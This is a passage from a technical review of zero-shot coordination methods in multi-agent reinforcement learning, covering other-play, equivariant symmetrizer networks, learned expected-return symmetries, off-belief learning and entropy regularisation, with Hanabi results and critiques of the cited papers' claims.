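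Even the rule "repeat what worked" depends on a shared way of describing actions. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this by adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two actions TOP and BOTTOM. The other uses the words TOTTOM and BOP, where TOTTOM means TOP up to a certain date and BOTTOM afterwards, and BOP means the reverse. If they match just before that date and both decide to repeat their action, they mismatch the next time, and each thinks the other has changed. Real designers are unlikely to use such odd words, but a preference for "simple" policies has the same weakness, because which policies look simple depends on how they are described.

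Bayesian updating doesn't solve the problem either. Goyal and Janssen give an example of a player who is certain that her partner will switch from right to left at some point, and always thinks it more likely than not that the switch will come in the next round. If the partner always plays right, no finite record of play contradicts her belief, so she keeps choosing left and they never match. A theorem by Kalai and Lehrer guarantees that players will eventually predict each other, but only if their initial beliefs give some weight to what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen think this condition introduces a convention about which beliefs are reasonable.

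People may not find a solution even when it is unique. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, Blume and Gneezy (1998) found evidence of optimal learning when they limited both the mental demands on players and the information they had. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered optimal learning.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988. Its answer, like other-play's, must not depend on how the players or their actions are named. But Treutlein and colleagues argue that the theory recognises too many symmetries when a task with several rounds is translated into its terms. It treats a player's decision after each possible history as a separate agent's, so a symmetry may rename the levers differently in the second round than in the first. The agents then can't repeat a successful choice in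 the next round, and a message could never acquire a meaning through use.

With two rounds and ten levers, a random choice matches one time in ten and earns an average of −0.8. Under Harsanyi and Selten's symmetries, the agents choose at random in both rounds and average −1.6 in total. Under other-play, they also average −0.8 in the first round. In the second, they repeat their choice after a match, and after a mismatch each tosses a coin to choose between the two levers they pulled. This earns 0.1 on average in the second round, so their total is −0.7. Harsanyi and Selten's definition includes too many symmetries for this game. Other-play has the opposite fault in the game with two levers, where it includes too few symmetries to rule out either of the tied plans. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate definition of symmetry would avoid both faults.

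Schelling's focal points depend on the labels that this setting removes. In his best-known example, two friends who have lost each other in New York City must each guess where the other will go. A famous meeting place stands out because of what both friends know about the city, although meeting anywhere else would be just as good. People often coordinate well this way. The label-free problem allows only solutions that follow from a task's rules and rewards, so a method can be optimal for it and still ignore the clues that people would use.

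### Are symmetric solutions stable?

An agent that respects symmetry may have to choose at random, as in the first round of the two-stage game. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied whether agents would keep such a policy if they, or their users, could change it. They considered teams whose members are interchangeable and follow the same strategy.

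One of their examples has two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis have to use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because its partner is equally likely to go either way. But if one starts to favour home, the other does better by favouring work, and together they can move towards a reward of 2.

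Emmons and colleagues proved that the first part of this example holds generally. If no small change to the shared strategy would raise the team's reward, then no single player can raise it by changing its own strategy, however large the change. To see why, suppose that one player could raise the reward by switching to some action, and let every interchangeable player shift a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ towards that action. The chance that exactly one player's choice changes is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so the original strategy was not a local optimum.

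A symmetric local optimum may not be stable when several agents change their strategies together. Emmons and colleagues proved that, except in games with certain ties in their payoffs, a symmetric local optimum is also locally optimal among asymmetric strategies only if it involves no randomness. They then generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were random, the best symmetric solution they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. It was always stable in games where the highest payoffs came from everyone choosing the same action.

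These theorems cover swaps of players, and Emmons and colleagues only conjecture that they extend to renamed actions. The matching game with two learning agents fits the conjecture. When both agents choose evenly between the actions, neither gains by changing alone, but if both start to favour the same action slightly, learning strengthens that preference. Agents trained with other-play could therefore come to favour one action if they continued training together in ordinary self-play.

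Randomness also complicates training. The general version of other-play that Treutlein and colleagues defined swaps interchangeable players as well as labels. In one of their examples, two players earn 1 if they choose different actions, −½ if both choose action 1 and −1 if both choose action 2. Assigning each player a different action scores only ⅛ under this version, because each player takes each role half the time. The players do slightly better, scoring 1/7, if both choose action 1 with probability 4/7. Hu and colleagues could run their original version as ordinary training on a modified task, but this doesn't work for the general version, because a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal policy without randomness and the general version's objective may not.

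### Do separate implementations agree?

Treutlein and colleagues recommended a setting in which designers share an idea but write their own code, which takes a lot of work to test. Wolski and colleagues approximated it in their Yokai experiment by pairing agents from different versions of one other-play program, a test they call cross-implementation cross-play. The 22 versions had 176 policies between them and differed in details such as the entropy coefficient, the discount factor and the limits on how much each update could change the network.

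All 11 versions that did well enough in self-play to be kept used networks with memory. Their cross-play scores were 4.89 within versions (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across versions (4.75 to 4.94). These intervals are wide enough that differences in code could still lower scores by about 0.3 points.

To keep a few bad runs from distorting these averages, Wolski and colleagues paired each seed with only one other seed in each version, rather than with every other seed. This mattered in at least one version, where three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents.

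The result covers one environment, one base algorithm (independent PPO) and one coordination method, and one team wrote all the variants. Wolski and colleagues also discarded the variants that trained badly, though in practice a partner's implementation might be one of them.

The comparison also can't show whether the objective has ties. If every version of a program produced equal numbers of repeaters and switchers in the two-stage lever game, cross-play would average 0 both within and across versions, so the test would show no difference. Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values. Groups of incompatible agents would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of strong and weak agents.

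## Can symmetry be built into the network, or learned from play?

An agent trained with other-play sees relabelled games but may only partly learn that the labels are interchangeable. In 2022, Muglich and colleagues proposed building this interchangeability into the network, so that its output respects the task's symmetries whatever it has learned. Their method still needs a list of the symmetries, and later researchers have tried to learn those symmetries from play.

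### Invariant and equivariant policies

Suppose a Hanabi player sees a playable red 1 in her partner's hand and hints "red". Now suppose we swap red and blue on every card, stack and earlier hint, so the partner holds a playable blue 1. A player with an equivariant policy hints "blue", because her action changes along with the colours. A player with an invariant policy still hints "red", which no longer points out the card.

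In symbols, let $g$ be a relabelling, let $L_g$ apply it to a history $\tau$, and let $K_g$ apply it to an action $a$. Then

$$\text{equivariant:}\ \ \pi(K_g a \mid L_g \tau) = \pi(a \mid \tau), \qquad \text{invariant:}\ \ \pi(a \mid L_g \tau) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

The two conditions are the same for actions that don't name a colour. If the partner plays her first card after a red hint, an equivariant policy has her do the same after a blue hint. She therefore can't use a code in which red means "play your first card" and blue means "discard it".

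### Averaging over relabellings

Muglich and colleagues' method uses a formula called the symmetrizer, which turns any network $\psi$ into an equivariant one. It makes a copy of the agent's history $x$ for each relabelling in a set $G$ and runs the network on every copy. It then translates each answer back into the original labels and averages the answers:

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x).$$

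To see why the result is equivariant, relabel the input with some $h$ from $G$ before applying the formula:

$$S(\psi)(L_h x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g L_h x).$$

Write $m$ for the combined relabelling $gh$. As $g$ runs through $G$, so does $m$, taking each value once. Since $K_m = K_g K_h$, we can replace $K_g^{-1}$ with $K_h K_m^{-1}$, which gives

$$S(\psi)(L_h x) = K_h\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{m \in G} K_m^{-1}\,\psi(L_m x) = K_h\,S(\psi)(x).$$

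Relabelling the input therefore relabels the output in the same way. The proof requires $G$ to be a group, which means that combining any two relabellings in $G$ gives another in $G$, and each can be undone by a relabelling in $G$. An arbitrary set of colour permutations would not be enough. If a network is already equivariant, every copy gives the same answer, so the symmetrizer leaves the network unchanged.

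In the matching game with two actions, averaging can remove the conflict between agents with opposite preferences, but also their ability to coordinate. Suppose a self-play agent picks action 1 with probability 90%. Swapping the actions gives a copy that picks it with probability 10%, and averaging the two gives an agent that picks each action with probability 50%. Before averaging, the agent scored 0.64 with a partner that shared its preference and −0.64 with one that had the opposite preference. After averaging, it scores 0 with both.

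Averaging can do better when the network outputs the value of each action, as the Hanabi agents in these experiments did. In the earlier three-action game, the reward is 2 for matching on action 1 or 2, −2 for mismatching on them, and always 1 for action 3. An agent whose partner always plays action 1 learns the values $(2, -2, 1)$. The swapped copy has the values $(-2, 2, 1)$, so the average is $(0, 0, 1)$. If the agent takes the highest-value action, it now plays the safe action 3, which it never did in self-play. Each averaged value is the action's expected reward with a partner who is equally likely to follow either convention.

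In a longer game, the values are also calculated as if the partner will keep following the agent's own conventions, so averaging gives only a rough estimate of how well an action would work with a stranger.

### Choosing a smaller group

The symmetrizer runs the network once for each relabelling. Hanabi's five colours require $5! = 120$ runs, and ten interchangeable colours would require 3,628,800. The copies can run in parallel, but this becomes impractical as the number grows. Muglich and colleagues therefore used two smaller groups, with 5 and 10 relabellings. If we arrange the colours in a ring, the first group contains its rotations, and the second adds its reflections.

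The rotations alone leave 10 of the 100,000 simple codes counted earlier, just as the full group of 120 does. In a simple code, only the colour of a hint determines whether the partner plays or discards a certain card. A rotation can turn any colour into any other, so an equivariant agent must respond to all five colours alike.

More complicated codes can survive, such as hinting the colour that comes after the playable card's colour in the ring. Rotations preserve this rule, but reflections turn "after" into "before". The order of the ring is also arbitrary, so designers who share no labels might choose different rings.

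### What equivariance added in Hanabi

Muglich and colleagues tested the symmetrizer both with agents trained for it and with agents that had already been trained. For the first test, they trained ten agents for each group, applying a random relabelling from the group to each training example, and then symmetrized the networks. They compared these agents with Hu and colleagues' 12 other-play agents, which had trained with all 120 relabellings. The average self-play scores of all three sets were between 23.93 and 23.96.

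| Agents | Cross-play | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play, 120 relabellings in training | 15.32 | 30.8% |
| Equivariant, 5 relabellings | 15.45 | 24.3% |
| Equivariant, 10 relabellings | 16.08 | 19.7% |

The gain of 0.76 points with ten relabellings is about as large as the combined standard error of the two averages. Teams with ten relabellings lost all their lives much less often than other-play teams, but they seem to have played less well otherwise. With lost games counted as 0, their remaining games must have averaged about 20 points, compared with about 22 for other-play.

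The sets also differed in network design. The other-play agents came in four designs, while the equivariant agents all had one ordinary layer followed by two layers with memory. Hu and colleagues found that design strongly affects cross-play, so these design differences may account for some of the gap. Muglich and colleagues warn that cross-play averages can also vary greatly with details such as batch size, the number of graphics processors and the random seeds.

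The second test avoids these problems because it compares the same agents before and after symmetrizing. It covered 12 SAD agents, 12 other-play agents, 5 agents from level 5 of off-belief learning, and 10 agents trained with independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns its own action values.

| Agents | Cross-play before | With 5 relabellings | With 10 relabellings | Share of the original SP-XP gap closed with 10 |
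|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 5% |
| IQL | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 | 24% |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 | 13% |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 | 28% |

Symmetrizing improved every type of agent without further training. The symmetrizer leaves an equivariant network unchanged, so the improvement in the other-play agents shows that training on relabelled games had not made them fully equivariant. Even after symmetrizing, they were still more than 7 points below their original self-play score, so imperfect equivariance explains only a small part of their gap.

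Muglich and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their method "greatly improves" on other-play and describe the gains from symmetrizing as highly statistically significant. The gains for SAD, IQL and other-play agents are significant at the 1% level, but SAD teams still lost all their lives in 82% of games. The gain for off-belief agents is only 0.12 points and is not significant at the 5% level (p between 0.08 and 0.10), but these agents had little room to improve, since they already lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of games.

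A policy can be equivariant and still play badly, as a coin toss in the three-action game shows. If an agent behaves very differently under each relabelling, symmetrizing can push it towards random play, because an average of many unrelated preferences is close to uniform. This may be why SAD agents, which learn especially specialised codes, gained nothing from the larger group. Equivariant agents can also disagree about anything the relabellings do not change, such as the meaning of rank hints.

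Networks with memory require another design choice, because each relabelled copy records the game in memory using its own labels. Muglich and colleagues averaged these memories after each step. When they instead kept only the original copy's memory, the IQL agents' score with ten relabellings fell from 13.62 to 13.32.

### Tracking equal rewards

The symmetrizer and other-play both need a designer to supply the relabellings, and a task may have few or none. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that a task's symmetries limit how well other-play can perform. One response is to look for choices that earn the same reward, even if no relabelling of the task connects them.

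Strawn and Ayanian's *Symmetry Agnostic Learning for Multi-Robot Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) applies this idea to robots that must each choose a location without communicating. The team earns nothing if two robots choose the same place. During training, the program records the reward for each joint action and groups those with equal rewards. When the agent selects a joint action, the program draws another from the same group and takes each robot's move from one of the two at random.

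In one game, two robots earn 1.0 if the first goes to location 3 and the second to location 5, or the other way round. Mixing these two joint actions sends both robots to the same place half the time, so their average reward falls to 0.5. Agents trained with reward tracking therefore learn to prefer a different pair of locations worth 0.8. They earned 0.8 both in training and with partners from other runs, while self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but less than 0.6 with partners from other runs.

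The method also worked with small flying robots. Pairs that used it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.52 for pairs trained in self-play. In simulations on 1,200 random maps with five robots and 11 locations, the method averaged 0.934 and self-play averaged 0.654. The published simulation results repeat some figures under two headings, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

Strawn and Ayanian acknowledge that large action spaces are a problem for this approach. Five robots with 11 locations already have 161,051 joint actions. In Hanabi, the cards differ from game to game and a game lasts many turns, so the same sequence would rarely appear twice in a table of complete sequences of play.

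### Expected return symmetries

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea for longer games. An expected return symmetry only has to turn the best self-play policies into other best self-play policies, whereas a symmetry of the task must preserve every reward and every transition between states.

The exact definition uses policies that sometimes explore worse actions. Let $Q^i_\pi(\tau,a)$ be the return that agent $i$ can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $\tau$ and everyone otherwise follows $\pi$. A Boltzmann exploratory policy chooses actions with probability

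$$\pi^i(a \mid \tau) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^i_\pi(\tau,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(Q^i_\pi(\tau,b)/\alpha\big)},$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ controls how often the agent takes worse actions. Let $\Pi^\alpha_*$ be the set of such policies with the highest self-play return. A relabelling $\phi$ of actions and observations is an expected return symmetry if

$$\phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*.$$

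Exploration matters because relabelling bad actions would not change the return of a policy that never takes them. Nor would swapping two bad actions change the return of a policy that takes them with equal probability. A Boltzmann exploratory policy takes a slightly bad action more often than a disastrous one, so swapping the two lowers its return.

Every symmetry of the task is also an expected return symmetry, because it leaves the return and all the action values unchanged. The reverse is not true. In one small game, two agents each choose action 0 or 1. If both choose 0, they earn 1 immediately. If both choose 1, they earn nothing at first but reach a total of 1 by a different path. If their choices differ, they earn nothing. Swapping the actions changes the rewards and the states that follow, so it is not a symmetry of the task. It is still an expected return symmetry, because the total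 for matching is the same either way.

If an agent chooses action 0 with probability $x$, its partner can expect a return of $x$ from action 0 and $1-x$ from action 1. A Boltzmann exploratory policy that both agents share therefore satisfies

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-1)/\alpha}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below ½, this equation has three solutions, ½ and one on each side of it. With $\alpha = \tfrac14$, for example, the agents choose action 0 about 98% of the time in one convention and 2% in the other. Swapping the actions turns each convention into the other, so the swap is an expected return symmetry.

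This game shows that the new class is larger, but not that it helps. The game has no safe action, so strangers who can't agree on a convention average ½ whatever method they use. When Muglich and colleagues ran their search on the game, they had to add a small bias against the relabelling that changes nothing, because that relabelling preserved the return equally well.

Muglich and colleagues gave an earlier example of how a larger class could help in the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. In their game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on for 0.01, leave it off for nothing, pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for correctly guessing "cat" and 11 for correctly guessing "dog", and loses 10 if he is wrong.

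Because the rewards differ, the task has no useful symmetries, and ordinary other-play is the same as self-play. Alice and Bob can agree on either of two light codes, both worth about 10.5, but if they use different codes they average about −10. If other-play treats the codes as equivalent, each code earns about 0.26 on average. Removing the barrier so that Bob can see the animal earns 5.5, so other-play then favours doing that.

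However, the two codes aren't quite equivalent under the exact definition. When Alice sees a dog, the correct signal is worth about 21.01 more than the wrong one in the first code and about 20.99 more in the second. Boltzmann exploratory policies depend on these differences, so relabelling one code gives only approximately the exploratory policy for the other. The current version of the paper uses the game with two paths instead.

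### Diverse partners or competent ones

Other-play works with any group of relabellings, including learned ones, and the choice of group determines which partners an agent meets in training. Muglich and colleagues argue that these partners should be diverse enough to represent the strangers an agent might meet, but should also play well.

If the group contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play becomes self-play. The partners are competent, but they all share the agent's conventions. At the other extreme, if the group contained every possible way of exchanging one policy for another, the agent would learn to play with a partner who acts almost at random, because most policies are poor.

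Expected return symmetries can connect good policies that differ in more than their labels, which makes the partners more diverse. But the definition guarantees only that relabelling won't make the best self-play policies worse, so it might still harm a policy that other-play has trained. In Hanabi, the drop in score was small. Five policies trained with learned relabellings averaged 23.59 when paired with relabelled versions of themselves, and 23.34 when the experimenters relabelled the policies before the same test.

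Designers could satisfy both requirements by choosing a group that leaves one particular policy unchanged. All their agents would then learn that policy, but only because the designers had agreed on a convention for that task in advance. Muglich and colleagues rule this out because it defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination.

### How agents learn the relabellings

In the Hanabi experiment, each agent learned its own relabellings in four steps.

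1. It trained six self-play policies with different seeds and then froze them.
2. It picked 64 random pairs of actions to swap. For each swap, it trained a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies would score as highly as possible under the new labels. It kept the 11 best relabellings.
3. It repeated the search with another 64 swaps. This time it also rewarded relabellings that preserved the score in combination with those from the first search, and that restored the original observations when applied twice. It again kept the best 11.
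4. It trained five policies with other-play, using the 11 relabellings from the second search, and selected the one with the highest return.

The search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi'}\big[J(\phi_\theta(\pi))\big],$$

where $\Pi'$ is the set of frozen policies and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the relabelling network. Maximising the score is enough because the frozen policies are already close to the best possible, so a relabelling can do little more than preserve their return.

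The learned relabellings are only approximate. The frozen policies averaged 24.04 with their original labels. Six other self-play policies, which the search had not used, averaged 23.32 after one relabelling from the second search, 22.16 after two in a row, and 20.94 after three. Applying the same relabelling twice should restore the original observations, but the average error was 16.7%, compared with 31.4% without the second search's extra rewards.

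Most of the learned relabellings can't be colour swaps. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions, which form 190 pairs, and only ten of these pairs consist of two colour hints. A random sample of 64 pairs contains between three and four colour-hint pairs on average. So at least seven of the 11 final relabellings must usually swap other actions, such as rank hints, which ordinary other-play never relabels.

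The search takes a lot of compute. The relabelling network for each swap trained on 2.25 billion steps of Hanabi, so the second search alone took 144 billion steps per agent. The networks also had to be initialised to leave every observation unchanged, because the search was very sensitive to its starting point.

### Results in each environment

The search was most accurate in a game with three levers and two rounds, where players earn 1 for each match. Each of five agents tried every permutation and found exactly the six symmetries of the task. With these symmetries, other-play can find Haller and Crawford's solution for three actions, which guarantees a match in the second round. Players then earn 4/3 on average, the best possible result for strangers.

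In OvercookedV2, Muglich and colleagues tested one small kitchen and used a different search. For each pair of self-play policies, they looked for a relabelling that made one policy work as well as possible with the other. The relabelling isn't limited to swapping two actions, but the search assumes that a relabelling can connect at least some of the policies. Each agent trained 12 self-play policies and kept 16 relabellings.

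The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 for self-play agents to 15.8 for agents trained with learned relabellings, while the average self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. Muglich and colleagues emphasise that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank, from about 156 points to 12, but almost all of that reduction came from worse self-play. The agents trained with learned relabellings still weren't good partners for strangers. The experiment had no group trained with the kitchen's known symmetries, so it doesn't show whether learned relabellings were better than those.

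The Hanabi results are much stronger. Each group had five agents trained with independent PPO. The last two columns show the median score after the experimenters also symmetrized the finished agents.

| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play | Median, symmetrized with colour permutations | Median, symmetrized with learned relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
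| Other-play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 9.91 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 | 22.50 | 22.25 |

Eleven approximate relabellings helped far more than all 120 exact ones and barely lowered self-play scores. The agents may have benefited because their training partners sometimes used rank hints and other actions differently. But they still had a convention of their own. The agent with the best cross-play score in this group consistently used one of the rank hints to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

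Another possible explanation is that the imperfect relabellings made training partners less predictable, so the agents relied less on fragile codes. A group trained with equally disruptive but arbitrary relabellings could distinguish between the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

Symmetrizing the finished agents added at most 1.8 points to the median. For the self-play agents, the median fell slightly with learned relabellings, and all its changes were within the margin of error. Muglich and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claims that symmetrizing improved every group and that learned relabellings worked better than colour permutations for the self-play agents.

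The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. Ordinary other-play scored 8.61 here but 15.32 in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which used a different learning algorithm. Self-play with independent PPO scored 4.02 here, but Forkel and colleagues later got 15.45 with the same algorithm and a low entropy coefficient, and 24.45 with a higher coefficient and no relabellings. Learned symmetries did much better than the other methods in the 2025 experiment, but they were not the best approach to two-player Hanabi, since off-belief agents had already scored 23.77 in the 2022 tests.

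### What the search can miss

Forkel and colleagues note that the search isn't guaranteed to find all of a task's symmetries. In Hanabi, it tries only about a third of the possible action swaps, and a relabelling that exchanges more than two actions appears only if the agent combines several swaps. If the frozen policies all share a convention, the search may keep a relabelling that works for them but not for other good policies. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the policies it starts from.

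Two designers may also learn different relabellings and so train their agents with different kinds of partners. The five Hanabi agents had each run their own search and still worked well together, but they all used the same code and settings. Wolski and colleagues point out that neither the 2022 study nor the 2025 one tested separate implementations, and their own Yokai experiment covered only ordinary other-play.

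Even a complete search would not solve the two-stage game with two levers, because no relabelling of the levers turns an agent that repeats its choice into one that switches. Muglich and colleagues suggest looking for transformations that do more than rename actions and observations.

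## Can training prevent arbitrary conventions without using symmetries at all?

Other-play and equivariant networks need a list of relabellings, which a designer must either write down or find through a computationally intensive search. Two other methods need no such list. Off-belief learning changes how agents interpret one another's past actions, while high-entropy training keeps their choices too random for an arbitrary code to become established.

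### The cat-and-dog game

A small signalling game shows how both methods work. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on, leave it off, show Bob the animal for a penalty of 3, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. If she doesn't bail out, Bob can guess "cat", guess "dog" or bail out himself for a reward of 1. The team gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

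Using the light doesn't reduce the score, so a team that trains together learns to signal with it. "On" can mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse. Either code earns 10 with a partner who shares it and −10 with a partner who uses the opposite one. If training runs split evenly between the two codes, partners from separate runs average 0. Revealing the animal requires no agreed code and earns 7 with any partner who then guesses the animal he sees.

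Hu and colleagues introduced the game in 2021, in a version where revealing the animal reduces the reward by 5. The version where it reduces the reward by 3 comes from Forkel and colleagues. Other-play would solve either version if a designer told the program that cats and dogs are interchangeable, because each code would then earn an average of 0, while revealing the animal would keep its full value.

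### Off-belief learning

In self-play, Bob reads the light being "on" as "cat" because Alice uses it that way, and Alice uses it that way because Bob reads it so. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by having an agent interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while assuming that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The reference policy usually picks actions at random.

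Suppose Bob sees the light go on. By Bayes' rule, his belief that the animal is a cat is

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\pi_0(\text{on} \mid \text{cat})}{\tfrac12\,\pi_0(\text{on} \mid \text{cat}) + \tfrac12\,\pi_0(\text{on} \mid \text{dog})} = \frac12,$$

because a random Alice switches the light on equally often for cats and dogs. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so Bob bails out for 1. If Alice shows him the animal, he knows the answer however she came to reveal it, and he earns 10. Alice can work out both replies. Either light signal is worth 1 to her, bailing out is worth 1 and revealing is worth 7, so she reveals.

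Hu and colleagues call this a grounded policy. An agent following it uses only the facts that an action directly reveals, and infers nothing from the partner's choice to take that action. Any reference policy that ignores private information leads to the same grounded policy, because its probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule as they do above.

In general, let $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ be the distribution over full histories $\tau$ that agent $i$ would infer from its own history $\tau^i$ if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. The value of action $a$ is

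$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big],$$

where $s$ is the present state, $\tau'$ is the history after the action and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected return when everyone follows $\pi_1$ from there. The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\kappa)$, where a low temperature $\kappa$ makes it choose the best action almost every time.

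Cognitive hierarchies also start from a random partner, but an agent at the first level assumes that this partner will keep acting at random. In the cat-and-dog game, a random Bob earns an average of only ⅓ even after he sees the animal, so it isn't worth giving up 3 to show him. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on their version of the game. Off-belief agents revealed the animal and earned 5 with every partner. Agents trained with cognitive hierarchies bailed out at the first level. At higher levels they learned arbitrary codes and scored 10 with some partners and −10 with others.

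### Why separate runs reach the same policy

The policy $\pi_1$ can be computed backwards from the end of the game. No reward follows the last action, so its value depends only on its own reward and on the belief, which $\pi_0$ fixes in advance. These values determine the last choice, which determines the values one turn earlier, and so on to the start of the game. An agent doesn't need to know what its partner means by an action at any step. The result is unique if $\pi_0$ gives every action some chance, so that a belief exists for every history, and $\kappa$ is above zero, so that tied actions get equal probabilities.

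A unique result also has to respect the task's symmetries. A random reference policy treats all labels alike, so relabelling $\pi_1$ gives a policy that meets the same definition. Since only one policy meets it, the relabelled policy must be $\pi_1$ itself. In theory, uniqueness also prevents separate runs from learning different codes for Hanabi's rank hints, which other-play cannot do.

The proof requires players to take turns. If two players act simultaneously in a game with one round, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues solve this by putting the players in order and hiding the first player's action from the second. In the earlier three-action game, the second player assumes that the first chose at random. Actions 1 and 2 are each worth ⅓ on average and action 3 is worth 1, so the second player picks action 3 and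 the team earns 1 whatever the first does. But designers have to agree on the order, because a different order can lead to a different policy.

### Higher levels

A grounded agent ignores useful evidence. If a Hanabi player goes out of her way to mention one card, that card probably matters. Hu and colleagues bring back such inferences one step at a time, by using the level 1 policy as the reference for level 2, level 2 as the reference for level 3, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past hints came from someone who tries to share useful facts. Hu and colleagues proved that each level does at least as well in self-play as the one before, apart from a loss that vanishes as the temperature approaches zero. (The bound they give for this loss is too small when agents have three or more actions, but the conclusion holds.)

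In the cat-and-dog game, level 2 should be the same as level 1, since a level 1 Alice has no reason to use the light differently for cats and dogs. But she seldom uses the light at all, so Bob's belief about what it means is based on few games. If an error leads him to put the probability that "on" means a cat above 55%, guessing becomes better than bailing out. Alice can then earn 10 by switching the light on for a cat, which restores the arbitrary code. Hu and colleagues saw their runs diverge at higher levels in this game and suggest a higher temperature as a remedy.

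For Hanabi, the method uses two neural networks. One learns to play, and the other, the belief network, learns to predict a player's hidden cards from games played by the reference policy. On each turn, the program draws a possible hand from the belief network and simulates a copy of the game with that hand. It applies the player's action in the copy, lets the partner respond, and uses the resulting rewards to train the playing network. This is more complicated than training directly on the reference policy's games, but that policy plays at random and hardly ever reaches the positions that good players reach.

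| Training in two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-play with the auxiliary task | 24.14 | 21.77 |

Each row averages five training runs. Level 1 agents scored almost 21 of the 25 points with no conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, mostly in positions where a card of that rank was safe in any colour. In three-player games, level 4 agents averaged 23.02 in cross-play.

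The belief network is the weak point because it learns from one level's games but has to infer hands in the next level's, which can look very different. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where a network trained on random games that score almost nothing is applied to the games of agents that score about 20. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem in a harder variant of Hanabi with two lives, in which impossible hands corrupted the imaginary games. By the end of level 1 training, the belief network produced a possible hand on only 83% of turns.

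Off-team belief learning addresses this problem by also training the belief network on histories from the next level's games. The actions in those histories came from the wrong policy, so the program can't use the real cards as the right answer. Instead, it samples a possible hand from the network's current belief, plays one more turn with the reference policy and trains the network on the result. The share of turns with a possible hand rose above 99.5%, and the level 1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

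Cui and colleagues applied the same idea to the playing agents, training each level in games with its neighbouring levels. In standard two-player Hanabi, cross-play scores with ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With both changes, the scores kept rising and reached 24.30 at level 5, then the record. They describe their procedures as rough approximations that don't converge to the exact solution.

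Off-belief learning takes a lot of computation. Each level needs its own belief network and its own agent, and the program must be able to build imaginary games with different hidden information. When Forkel and colleagues trained six levels for two-player Hanabi, one run took more than 240 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with a little over 40 hours for an ordinary agent with a similar network.

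### How entropy stops a code from forming

The cheaper alternative, which Forkel and colleagues presented in November 2025 and revised in 2026, is to turn up a setting that most training programs already have. Entropy measures how random a choice is. For an agent that picks action 1 with probability $p$ and action 2 otherwise, it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the agent is certain and highest when it gives both actions even odds. Training programs often add a small entropy bonus so that agents keep exploring. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts relative to the reward.

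The bonus changes how a small lean grows in the matching game with two actions. The slope of $H$ with respect to the first agent's logit $x$ is $-p(1-p)x$, so the earlier learning equations become

$$x' = p(1-p)\big[2(2q-1) - \alpha x\big], \qquad y' = q(1-q)\big[2(2p-1) - \alpha y\big].$$

Near indifference, this gives

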